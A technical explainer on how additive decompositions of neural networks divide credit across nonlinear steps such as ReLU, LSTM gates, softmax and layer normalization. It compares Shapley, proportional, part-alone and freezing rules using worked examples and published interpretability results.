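# Splitting nonlinear interactions in additive decompositions of neural networks

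## Why a sum of parts has no unique path through a nonlinear step

An additive decomposition of a neural network expresses one of the network's internal states as a sum of parts and assigns each part to a source, such as an input word or a component of the network. Researchers use these sums to find out which sources produced an output. They split the state at one layer and follow each part through the later layers to the output, or they work backward from the output. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes. Most recent work applies it to transformers, the usual architecture of large language models.

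A linear step can be applied to each part of a sum separately, and the results add up to the full output. A nonlinear step mixes the parts, and the mathematics doesn't determine how much of the result belongs to each one. Every method therefore needs a splitting rule, which divides the output of a nonlinear step among the parts of its input. A part's share is the portion the rule assigns to it. Two researchers who use different rules can credit different components, even when they study the same network on the same sentence.

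### The transformer as a running sum

A transformer language model cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and converts each token into a vector, its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token position the residual stream. It equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all previous layers. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) writes this sum component by component as Xⱼ = Σₖ cₖⱼ, where Xⱼ is the state at position j and each cₖⱼ is the vector contributed there by one attention head, one feed-forward layer or the embedding.

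Attention heads move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream by three learned matrices to give each position a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another's key is a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. A layer has several heads, and Elhage and colleagues show that each one supplies its own term by splitting the layer's joint output matrix into one block per head.

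A feed-forward layer (or MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies an activation function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a smooth function with a similar shape. In GPT-2, attention and feed-forward layers both take a normalized copy of the stream. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, a common variant, does not subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square. The divisor in both cases is called the normalizer. After the last layer, a final normalization and one more matrix turn the stream into logits, one score per token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

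A matrix can be applied to each part of a sum separately: W(a + b) = Wa + Wb. In *Local Interpretation of Transformer Based on Linear Decomposition*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove that this is the only reasonable way to split a linear step, where a reasonable split assigns each input wholly to its own group and commutes with addition and with multiplication by a matrix.

The sum is easy to check. In *How to Dissect a Muppet*, Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022) rebuilt the output vectors of BERT, an earlier transformer, from four terms (input, attention, feed-forward layers and biases) and matched the real vectors to within 10⁻⁷. They also warn that the terms are not independent. The normalizer that rescales each term depends on the size of all the earlier ones, and the feed-forward term contains a nonlinearity that they could not break down further.

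### Four steps that mix the parts

If source A contributes a to some state and source B contributes b, four kinds of step in a transformer do not keep the two contributions separate.

- A product of two sums: (a + b)(a′ + b′) = aa′ + bb′ + (ab′ + ba′). The term aa′ comes from A and bb′ from B. The bracket is an interaction term, a piece of the output that depends on both parts jointly. Attention scores have this form, because the query and the key are each linear in the stream.
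- An activation applied to a sum: φ(a + b) ≠ φ(a) + φ(b) in general. For example, ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2, while ReLU(2 − 1) = 1.
- A vector divided by its own norm: (a + b)/‖a + b‖, where ‖a + b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² + 2a·b. The numerator splits. The divisor does not, and it contains a cross term of its own.
- Softmax: the weight on position i is exp(aᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ + bⱼ). The exponential turns the sum into the product exp(aᵢ)·exp(bᵢ), and the divisor mixes in every part at every other position.

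The evidence is against ignoring the nonlinear steps in BERT's feed-forward layers or treating them as nearly linear. Mickus and colleagues fitted the best linear map from each layer's input to its output on almost 900,000 tokens of European Parliament text, and the maps left between 30% and 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

The final softmax raises the same problem when explaining a probability. Logits are a linear projection of the summed component outputs, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) sets out, so they split into a sum of component contributions once the final normalizer is fixed, but probabilities don't. *IG-Lens* (2026) describes a way to get an exact sum for probabilities by integrating the slope of the final readout along a path that visits the layers' states in order, and crediting each stretch of the path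 to the layer where it ends. Each layer's credit still depends on the path chosen.

### One neuron, two parts

A ReLU neuron receives 2 from part A and −1 from part B. The sum is 1, so the neuron outputs 1, but there is no unique way to divide that output between A and B.

Adding A first raises the output from 0 to ReLU(2) = 2, so A's share is 2. Adding B then lowers the output to 1, so B's share is −1.

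If we add B first, the output stays at ReLU(−1) = 0, so B gets a share of 0. Adding A then raises the output to 1, so A gets 1.

Nothing about the neuron favours either order, since the two numbers arrive together. Averaging over both orders gives (1.5, −0.5).

Each of these answers satisfies completeness, meaning that the shares add up exactly to the output. (For functions that are not zero at zero, the shares add up to the change in output from a baseline input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) state completeness in that form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*.) But completeness gives only one equation, s_A + s_B = 1, for two unknowns, so the pair (7, −6) also satisfies it. With n parts, n − 1 of the shares can be chosen freely.

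Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, pass a prediction score backward through a network and keep the total constant from layer to layer. They acknowledge that this constraint, completeness, does not determine a unique decomposition, even for a linear classifier with a bias. For example, the score can be divided in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term, which gives every input the same sign as the prediction, including inputs that pulled the score the other way. Yang and colleagues resolve the linear case by requiring that splitting commute with matrices. ReLU is not a matrix, so splitting it requires a further principle.

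### The rules on offer

Published methods draw mostly on four rules.

- The part-alone rule runs the function on one part by itself and gives everything left over to the rest.
- The order-averaging rule adds the parts in every possible order and averages what each one changes. This is the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, and contextual decomposition, an early method for recurrent networks, applies it inside the network's gates.
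- The proportional rule divides the output in proportion to each part's share of the summed input. Bach and colleagues propose it as a natural choice and note that it needs a repair when the sum comes close to zero.
- The tangent rule multiplies each part by the function's slope at the actual input. It usually leaves a remainder, so completeness fails unless some other rule places the remainder.

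The table applies them to the neuron above, to the same neuron with inputs 1 and −2, and to the cube of 5 + 1. The cube example and its 170/46 and 180/36 splits come from *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019); the other entries follow by arithmetic. Each cell gives A's share, then B's.

| Rule | ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 | ReLU(1 − 2) = 0 | (5 + 1)³ = 216 |
|---|---|---|---|
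| Part-alone, run on A | 2, −1 | 1, −1 | 125, 91 |
| Part-alone, run on B | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 215, 1 |
| Order-averaging | 1.5, −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 170, 46 |
| Proportional | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 180, 36 |
| Tangent | 2, −1 | 0, 0 | 540, 108 (remainder −432) |

The proportional and tangent rules always give the same result for ReLU, because the function is a straight line through zero on either side of its kink. The rules all give different results for the cube, and also for GELU, which has no straight stretch near zero.

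In the middle column, A pushes the neuron toward firing and B shuts it off. The proportional and tangent rules assign zero to both parts because the output is zero, while order-averaging gives A a positive share and B a negative share of the same size. The zeros may be enough for someone who wants to know what the neuron passed on to later layers, but they don't show that B silenced it. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this problem with slopes using the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat at 2, so the slope there gives x no credit for the rise.

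Averaging over orders gives the Shapley value, and *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a proof that only the Shapley value meets four conditions: a part that never changes anything gets nothing, relabelling the parts doesn't change their shares, the shares add up to the total, and the shares for a sum of functions are the sums of the shares for each function. But that theorem covers only parts that are either present or absent, and an activation can also be present at half strength. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that infinitely many methods meet the four standard conditions in the continuous setting, so singling one out takes more axioms. One option is to add an axiom about units of measurement and require that shares be proportional to the inputs whenever the function depends only on their sum (with a zero baseline). This gives integrated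 gradients, which averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input. If you instead require that a part's share never fall when the part grows and the function is increasing in it, you get order-averaging.

So choosing between the rules means choosing between their axioms, and no set of axioms is obviously better. For example, a function might return the smaller of two inputs, which both start at zero and end at 1 and 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the smaller input, because only that input limits the result. Order-averaging attributes ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, concede that it seems "somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

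Additive decompositions split a network step by step, and a rule that is unique and symmetric at a single step can lose both properties over two steps. Sundararajan and Najmi take the product x₁x₂x₃ with every input equal to 1. Order-averaging over the whole function gives each input ⅓. If the network computes the same function by first multiplying x₁ by x₂ and then multiplying the result by x₃, order-averaging at each multiplication gives ½ to x₃ and ¼ to each of the others. If it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the ½ goes to x₁ instead.

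### Freezing

Many methods avoid part of the problem by freezing quantities computed from the input, such as attention weights or normalizers, which means treating them as constants for that input. Division by a constant and weighted sums with constant weights both split exactly across the parts. The network's output stays the same because each constant is the value the network computed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) applies freezing to layer normalization in a transformer that plays the board game Othello, and describes it as a widely applied trick. Yang and colleagues freeze attention weights and normalizers and treat ReLU as a mask of ones and zeros fixed by the input, which makes the whole transformer linear for that input. *DePass* (2025) carries a full set of component vectors for every token forward through normalization,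 attention and feed-forward layers.

The drawback of freezing a number is that no part gets credit for producing it. If one word causes an attention head to attend to another, a method that freezes attention credits only the second word.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters. They ran integrated gradients twice, once in full and once with the influence through attention weights and normalizers cut off. Each time, they deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the model's probability for its own answer fell. A larger fall means the method found more important tokens. Cutting the influence raised the score from 43.60 to 45.58 on the SST-2 sentiment dataset and from 30.56 to 46.08 on IMDB film reviews, but lowered it slightly, from 68.23 to 67.92, on English-to-German translation. These results are decent support for freezing when the aim is to find the words that matter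 to a classifier, but weaker support when the aim is to explain why a head attended where it did, which the test did not measure.

### From shares to circuits

A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that researchers think is responsible for a behaviour. To find one from shares, a method works through the network step by step, scores every component or connection for a given output, and keeps the highest-scoring ones or those above a threshold. Chen and colleagues, for instance, pass credit backward from a chosen logit, rank the resulting paths, and drop any contribution smaller than 0.001.

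When a circuit includes only the parts whose shares exceed a threshold in absolute value, the choice of splitting rule can change which parts it includes. In the earlier example of a neuron with inputs 2 and −1, the proportional rule gives shares of (2, −1), so both parts pass a threshold of 0.6 and enter the circuit. Order-averaging gives (1.5, −0.5), so only A does.

Patching is a check that needs no splitting rule. The experimenter replaces an activation with one from another input, or with an average, and measures the change in output. Path patching restricts the replacement to chosen routes from one component to another. The experimenter still has to choose what to put in place of the original. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that replacing activations with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average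 activation as a kind of bias, and used averages over related sentences instead. Patching every connection separately is also slow. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, describes attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from slopes and so relies on the tangent idea again.

Shares and patching measure different things, because a component can contribute a lot to the output on every prompt without being what makes a particular task succeed. Chen and colleagues found that components in the earliest layer of GPT-2 small received high credit whether or not the task was present in the prompt, much as a bias term would.

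### The IOI task

The standard test is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model must complete "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated one. GPT-2 small averages a difference of 3.56 and gives the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of their sentences.

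Working backward from the logits with path patching, they identified a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. The patched-in activations came from sentences with the same grammatical structure but three unrelated names, which remove the information needed for the task. For the Alice and Bob prompt, the classes are as follows.

| Head type | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | the word after the first "Bob" | copies information about "Bob" one place forward |
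| Duplicate Token | second "Bob", attending to the first | signals that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | second "Bob", attending to the word after the first | produces the same signal, using the Previous Token heads' output |
| S-Inhibition | final word, attending to the second "Bob" | steers the Name Movers away from "Bob" |
| Name Mover | final word, attending to the names | copies the name it attends to ("Alice") into the output |
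| Negative Name Mover | final word, attending to the names | writes against the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | final word | takes over if the Name Movers are removed |

The circuit specifies connections as well as heads. Previous Token heads feed the keys of the Induction heads. Duplicate Token and Induction heads feed the values of the S-Inhibition heads, which feed the queries of the Name Movers. The circuit is therefore hard for a splitting rule to recover, because the rule has to identify both the right heads and whether they act through keys, values or queries.

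The circuit is an imperfect answer key. When every head outside it is replaced by its average, the circuit keeps 87% of the model's logit difference. But removing all the Name Movers from the full model reduces that difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently, and found sets that produced a gap of 3.09, nearly the whole effect. They call this a test of completeness, by which they mean that the circuit contains every head the model uses, not that shares add up.

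The IOI circuit analysis also excluded feed-forward layers and layer normalization. Removing most feed-forward layers one at a time did little harm, but removing all of them after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. Comparison with the IOI circuit can therefore provide evidence for or against a way of splitting attention, but it tests a way of splitting GELU only indirectly, through the attention heads that the credit reaches afterwards.

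## Recurrent gates: averaging over the order of the parts

*Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) introduced contextual decomposition to measure how much a chosen phrase contributes to the prediction of a long short-term memory network (LSTM). LSTMs, the dominant language models before transformers, read a text one word at a time and carry a running state forward. At every word they apply activation functions to sums and multiply sums by other sums, so a method that follows a phrase through an LSTM needs splitting rules for both operations.

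An LSTM keeps a cell state c, which works as a memory, and a hidden state h, which feeds the output and the next step. When it reads word t, with embedding xₜ, it computes:

- a forget gate f = σ(Wxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁ + b), and an input gate i and output gate o of the same form
- new content g = tanh(Wxₜ + Vhₜ₋₁ + b)
- the new cell state cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g
- the new hidden state hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Each line has its own learned matrices W and V and its own bias b. ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. So f sets how much of the old memory is kept, i sets how much new content is added, and o sets how much of the memory reaches the output.

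Contextual decomposition writes the hidden and cell states as sums of two parts, hₜ = βₜ + γₜ and cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ. The relevant part β holds what comes from the phrase being scored alone, and the irrelevant part γ holds everything that involves other words, including their interactions with the phrase. After the last word, the output matrix multiplies the two parts separately, and its product with β is the phrase's score. Scoring a different phrase requires running the network again with a different split.

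### Dividing tanh and sigmoid

The sum inside a gate has at most four terms: the current word Wxₜ, the carried-over phrase Vβₜ₋₁, the carried-over context Vγₜ₋₁, and the bias b. Murdoch and colleagues want to give each term yᵢ a share L(yᵢ) so that tanh(y₁ + … + y_N) = L(y₁) + … + L(y_N).

If the terms have an order, a telescoping sum does this. Each term gets the change it makes when it joins the terms before it:

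L′(yₖ) = tanh(y₁ + … + yₖ) − tanh(y₁ + … + yₖ₋₁)

The intermediate values cancel when the shares are added. Murdoch and Arthur Szlam had used this formula in 2017, in a setting where the terms came in a natural order. The current word, the phrase and the context have no such order inside a gate, so Murdoch and colleagues average over every possible one. With two terms, this gives

L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)]

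For y₁ = 2 and y₂ = −1, the shares are 1.24 and −0.48, which add up to tanh(1) = 0.76. Four terms have only 24 orders, so the exact average takes little computation.

When one of the terms is a bias, however, they use only the orders that put it first, because this improved their results. With four terms, including the bias, that leaves six orders.

The exception also determines which term includes the sigmoid's value at zero. Since σ(0) = ½, the differences add up to the gate's value minus ½, and the remaining ½ must be added to some term. Murdoch and colleagues say only that the sigmoid's shares follow by analogy with tanh. If the bias comes first and receives all of σ(b), its share includes the ½.

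Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, object that putting the bias first gives it a share that doesn't depend on the size of the other terms and tends to be too large. They average over all orders instead. For example, in tanh(3 + 1), where 3 comes from a word and 1 is the bias, putting the bias first gives 0.76 to the bias and 0.24 to the word. Averaging over both orders gives 0.38 to the bias and 0.62 to the word.

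### Which products belong to the phrase

Once every gate is a sum of shares, the products f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ and i ⊙ g expand into cross terms, and the method must specify which of them go into β. The averaging rule doesn't determine this choice, because the terms add up to the exact product however they are assigned.

Murdoch and colleagues put a product into β only if both factors come from the phrase, or one comes from the phrase and the other is a bias, and put all other products into γ. Jumelet and colleagues count the terms after merging the current word with β or γ, which leaves three terms in each gate. The forget product then has six cross terms and the input product has nine. Murdoch and colleagues' rule assigns five of these 15 to β.

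Jumelet and colleagues think this loses information. In "The boys near the car greet", the form of the verb depends on "boys", but the words in between determine when the network should use that information. An LSTM can use those words to open a gate, which it multiplies by its memory of "boys", and the original assignment gives the product to the context. Their version, generalized contextual decomposition, gives the phrase any product in which the phrase supplies the content and the context supplies the gate. The reverse case stays in γ. They also give the phrase the products of two biases, but only while the network is reading the phrase.

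To see the size of the difference, suppose one entry of the forget gate is 0.9, made up of 0.3 from the phrase, 0.4 from the context and 0.2 from the bias. Suppose also that the old cell entry is 2, made up of 3 from the phrase and −1 from the context. Their product is 1.8.

| Assignment of the product 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | Phrase (β) | Context (γ) |
|---|---|---|
| Original: phrase × phrase and phrase × bias | 1.5 | 0.3 |
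| Generalized: also context's gate × phrase's content | 2.7 | −0.9 |
| Generalized, without any bias products | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| Order-averaging, with the bias always present | 1.95 | −0.15 |

The context holds a negative number in memory, but the original assignment gives it a positive share because it also receives the 0.4 × 3 that its gate let through. For the forget gate, the generalized assignment is the same as freezing, because it multiplies the phrase's content by the whole gate. Murdoch and colleagues also freeze the output gate, because splitting it did not improve their results. The β that reaches the output therefore contains a factor that depends on the context. The same choice between splitting and freezing arises for attention scores in transformers.

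Completeness can't be used to choose between these assignments. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, found that the two parts reproduced their LSTM's logits with a mean relative error below 10⁻⁵. They point out that this figure doesn't measure a second source of error, which is how credit is divided between the phrase and its interactions with other words.

The original tests don't separate the two choices either. Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs to classify film and Yelp reviews as positive or negative, then compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, which they treated as a standard. Their comparison with the 2017 method comes closest to testing the fixed order. Contextual decomposition's scores correlated better with the coefficients on film reviews (0.76 against 0.49) and slightly worse on Yelp reviews (0.52 against 0.56). The methods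 differ in more than the order of terms, so this is weak evidence for averaging.

The results for phrases are stronger. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative, while the four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or negative. Murdoch and colleagues also collected film reviews containing a phrase, one to two thirds the length of the review, whose sentiment was the opposite of the whole review's. They measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Contextual decomposition reached 0.74, the plain gradient 0.61 and integrated gradients 0.33. The assignment of products probably explains most of this advantage, because it keeps the influence of "used to be" out of the score for "my favorite".

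### Number and gender

Jumelet and colleagues used different sets of products to ask where a language model's grammatical knowledge comes from. They took a two-layer LSTM trained on Wikipedia text and tested whether it gave the higher score to the verb form that agrees with the subject. Some sentences contained a distractor, a second noun between the subject and the verb. They then repeated the test with only part of the score:

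- The subject's share uses the generalized assignment above.
- The biases' share leaves out the content of all the words and collects what comes from the biases and the initial state, though the sentence still influences the gates.
- The subject's share without biases drops every product that involves a bias.

They ran all of this twice, once averaging over all orders and once with the bias first. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs under each.

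| Subject | Full model | Subject's share: all orders / bias first | Biases' share: all orders / bias first | Subject without biases: all orders / bias first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, no distractor | 100 | 73.3 / 100 | 97.3 / 100 | 69.7 / 7.7 |
| Plural, no distractor | 100 | 100 / 100 | 32.7 / 7.3 | 100 / 65.7 |
| Singular, plural distractor | 87.2 | 90.3 / 91.7 | 98.8 / 100 | 60.5 / 14.3 |
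| Plural, singular distractor | 92.0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 82.7 |

The biases alone nearly always favour the singular verb. Removing the bias products lowers accuracy for singular subjects but leaves it at or near 100% for plural ones, at least when averaging over all orders. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model has a singular default, stored partly in its biases, and predicts a plural only when the subject provides evidence for one. The default doesn't come from word frequency, because the plural verb forms in the test were over five times as common as the singular forms in the training text.

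The direction of this finding holds under both order rules, as Jumelet and colleagues rightly stress, but its size depends on the rule. For a singular subject with no distractor, removing the bias products leaves 69.7% of verbs correct under one rule and 7.7% under the other. Someone who saw only the second figure would conclude that the subject provides almost no evidence for a singular verb. Jumelet and colleagues noticed the effect of the order rule only after peer review, and changed their published numbers.

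The gender experiment used sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because", with "he" or "she" to follow. The biases' share favoured "he" in every sentence of every condition. When both people were women, the full model preferred "he" in only 1.2% of sentences, but the subject's share preferred it in 77.2%. Most of that gap comes from the output layer's bias, which is 7.75 for "he" and 6.09 for "she". Without this output bias, the subject's share preferred "he" in 0.8% of sentences. When stereotypically female occupations replaced the unambiguous words, it still preferred "he" in 75.6%, so a word like "nurse" was weak evidence for "she" in this model. Changing the order rule to put the bias first in the gates lowered the subject's preference for "he" from 77.2% to 50% when both people were women.

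These experiments show that a researcher can reverse the predicted verb by changing which products count. The tables have no column for the original five products, so they don't show whether the generalized assignment is better than the original one. The case for the generalized assignment depends on the argument about timing.

Kersten, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, later applied the generalized version to English and Dutch models. In an English LSTM with an added attention layer, a plural subject with no distractor contributed more to the correct verb than to the incorrect one in only 11.7% of sentences, although the model chose the correct verb in 99.3%. They question whether a singular default can explain such attributions, since their models did well on both singular and plural subjects. This is a weak objection to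 the earlier finding, because Jumelet's model also scored 100% on simple sentences of both kinds. The attributions could also reflect the rules that Kersten and colleagues had to add for normalization and softmax, which run the relevant part by itself. But those rules can't be the whole explanation, because in their plain English LSTM, which didn't use them, the subject contributed more to the correct verb in only 35.7% of the same sentences.

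### A simpler rule for ReLU

In *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) extended contextual decomposition to other architectures, including image classifiers that use ReLU. They first used order-averaging, then replaced it with the part-alone rule, which changes β to ReLU(β) and assigns the rest of the ReLU's output to γ.

They made this change because the order-averaging version did not perform well on deep networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It gave very large scores to regions of the image that should not have influenced the prediction, and the part-alone rule prevented this. They also changed how linear layers treat biases, dividing each bias between β and γ in proportion to the absolute size of the two terms, which made the heat maps less noisy. Neither change had much effect on their smaller networks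 for film reviews and handwritten digits.

The evidence for the new ReLU rule is suggestive at best, since it consists of heat maps that look more sensible. Singh and colleagues don't explain why the scores grew so large. One possible reason is that order-averaging often passes on a negative share when β is negative, so positive and negative shares can both grow through many layers while their sum stays moderate. The part-alone rule instead sets a negative β to zero at every ReLU.

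The new rule has a drawback for comparing parts. For the neuron with inputs 2 and −1, the method gives A a score of 2 when A is the relevant part, and gives B a score of 0 when B is the relevant part. These scores add up to 2, but the neuron's output is 1. Order-averaging gives A 1.5 and B −0.5 whichever part is called relevant.

### What the Shapley axioms settle

The average over orders has a better theoretical pedigree than the part-alone rule, because it is the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 problem was to divide the proceeds of a game among n players who cooperate. Let v(S) be what a subset S of the players can earn, with v(∅) = 0. Player i's share is

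φᵢ(v) = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, describes the result as the expected change that i makes when the players arrive in random order.

The four conditions given earlier determine this formula. Game theorists call them efficiency (the shares add up to the total), symmetry (relabelling doesn't matter), null player (a player who never changes v gets nothing) and linearity (the shares for a sum of games are the sums of the shares). (Shapley's own list, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry gives it, has three, because his efficiency axiom also covers null players.)

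*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* proves the uniqueness theorem, which says that no other formula works. The proof starts with a game that pays 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T are null, so they get nothing. Symmetry makes the members' shares equal, and efficiency makes each share 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity fixes the shares for all games.

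With two parts, the formula reduces to φ_A = v(A) + ½[v(AB) − v(A) − v(B)], so each part gets what it produces alone plus half of the interaction term in brackets. For ReLU(2 − 1), the interaction term is 1 − 2 − 0 = −1, which gives φ_A = 1.5 and φ_B = −0.5. The part-alone rule applied to A differs only in giving the whole interaction term to B.

*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely even if they are imposed only on one game, its subgames (the same game with fewer players), and the sums and differences of those. This largely answers the objection that linearity is an odd requirement for someone who has a single network and no interest in sums of games.

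Contextual decomposition only partly satisfies the axioms. It breaks symmetry both by putting the bias first and by the way it assigns products, giving the whole interaction between phrase and context to one side, whereas the Shapley value would split it equally. Kersten and colleagues call the method a polynomial-time approach to approximating Shapley values, but that description fits its treatment of activation functions better than its treatment of products.

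Breaking symmetry can be justified. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that the four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models. A bias is present before the network processes any word, which is a reason to put it first in the order. The reason for the assignment of products is different. It is made that way because β is supposed to measure what the phrase does by itself.

### What the axioms leave open

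The uniqueness theorem applies to a given game v. A neural network doesn't come with one, so the researcher has to construct it. Sundararajan and Najmi say that different constructions give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". For step-by-step methods, constructing v requires at least three decisions.

The shares also depend on what a part's absence means. Contextual decomposition replaces an absent term with zero inside each gate. Suppose instead that B's contribution to the ReLU neuron is usually −3, and we use that value when B is absent, while still using zero for A. With A contributing 2 and B contributing −1, A alone gives ReLU(2 − 3) = 0, B alone gives ReLU(−1) = 0, and both together give 1. Each part's share is then 0.5. B's share was −0.5 with the zero reference, and it changes sign because −1 lowers the output compared with 0 but raises it compared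 with −3. Neither reference is wrong, and the axioms hold for both. Jumelet and colleagues faced a similar choice when setting the network's initial state. They used the state that follows a full stop and an end-of-sentence marker because it gave better results than zeros.

The shares also depend on how the parts are grouped. Murdoch and colleagues treat the current word and the carried-over phrase as separate terms in a gate, whereas Jumelet and colleagues add them together first. Suppose A's contribution of 2 consists of 1 from the current word and 1 from the earlier part of the phrase. Averaging over the six orders of 1, 1 and −1 gives B a share of −0.67 and the two halves of A a combined share of 1.67. When A was a single part, B's share was −0.5 and A's was 1.5. Saphra and Lopez use a related effect to measure how strongly two words interact. They subtract the two words' scores from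 the score of the pair and take the size of the remainder. At a given distance in the sentence, this size tended to be larger for words that were closer in the grammatical structure.

The third decision is whether to average at each step or over the whole network. This choice already changed the shares for the product x₁x₂x₃, and with an activation function between the steps, it can also change how strongly one part appears to oppose another. Suppose a second step squares the ReLU neuron's output, h = ReLU(2 − 1), so the final output is h² = 1.

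Step by step, order-averaging first divides h into 1.5 and −0.5. It then divides the square of their sum:

- A gets ½[1.5² − 0] + ½[1² − (−0.5)²] = ½(2.25 + 0.75) = 1.5
- B gets ½[(−0.5)² − 0] + ½[1² − 1.5²] = ½(0.25 − 1.25) = −0.5

Over the whole function, A alone gives ReLU(2)² = 4, B alone gives ReLU(−1)² = 0, and both together give 1:

- A gets ½[4 − 0] + ½[1 − 0] = 2.5
- B gets ½[0 − 0] + ½[1 − 4] = −1.5

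Both pairs add up to 1, and both come from the Shapley formula. They differ because the second step of the stepwise calculation uses h = 1.5, whereas the network produces h = 2 from A alone, and squaring makes the difference larger. The stepwise shares understate how much B reduced the output.

Li and Cui (2019), in *Shapley Interpretation and Activation in Neural Networks*, found the same problem when they passed Shapley shares backward through layers of ReLU neurons. They call the result "only a crude approximation" for deep networks, because it treats the neurons as independent. If two neurons in successive layers can never be active together, no credit should pass through the pair, but their formula passes some. The formula is also approximate at a single neuron. For inputs of 2 and −1, it gives the proportional rule's answer, (2, −1), instead of the exact Shapley values, (1.5, −0.5).

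Averaging over the whole network avoids the stepwise error but takes far more computation. Li and Cui note that the exact values require random sampling, with a separate simulation for every layer whose units the researcher wants to score. Contextual decomposition needs one modified forward pass per phrase, which also gives the phrase's share of every intermediate state.

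## Layer normalization: fixing the divisor, splitting it or removing it

GPT-2 small normalizes the residual stream 25 times, twice in each of its 12 layers and once before the logits, so any method that follows parts through the network needs a rule for this step. As a formula, LayerNorm is

LN(x) = scale ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + offset

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries.

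Most of layer normalization is linear. Subtracting the mean and applying the learned scale each multiply the vector by a fixed matrix, so both act on each part separately. The offset is a constant that belongs to no part, like a bias. Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* that researchers can fold all three into the weights of neighbouring layers. After that, both LayerNorm and RMSNorm just divide the vector by a number proportional to its length. That number depends on every part, and the rules below differ only in how they treat it.

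### Five ways to divide (3, 4)

Suppose the stream is x = (3, 4), the sum of (3, 0) from source A and (0, 4) from source B. RMSNorm without a learned scale divides x by √((9 + 16)/2) ≈ 3.54 and outputs (0.85, 1.13).

| Rule | A's share | B's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | (0.85, 0) | (0, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Part-alone, run on A | (1.41, 0) | (−0.57, 1.13) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Part-alone, run on B | (0.85, −0.28) | (0, 1.41) | (0.85, 1.13) |
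| Order-averaging | (1.13, −0.14) | (−0.28, 1.27) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Tangent | (0.54, −0.41) | (−0.54, 0.41) | (0, 0) |

Freezing divides each part by 3.54, the normalizer of the whole vector. *DePass* handles RMSNorm this way. Freezing gives the same result as applying the proportional rule to each entry.

Kersten and colleagues added the part-alone rule to contextual decomposition for layer normalization, assigning the offset to the irrelevant part. Their softmax rule has the same form. With A as the relevant part, the normalizer is √(9/2) = 2.12, and A's share is 3/2.12 = 1.41.

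B's share then has −0.57 in the first entry, although B contributed nothing there. A alone would have produced 1.41, and B lowered that to 0.85 by making the vector longer. Freezing the divisor leaves this interaction out.

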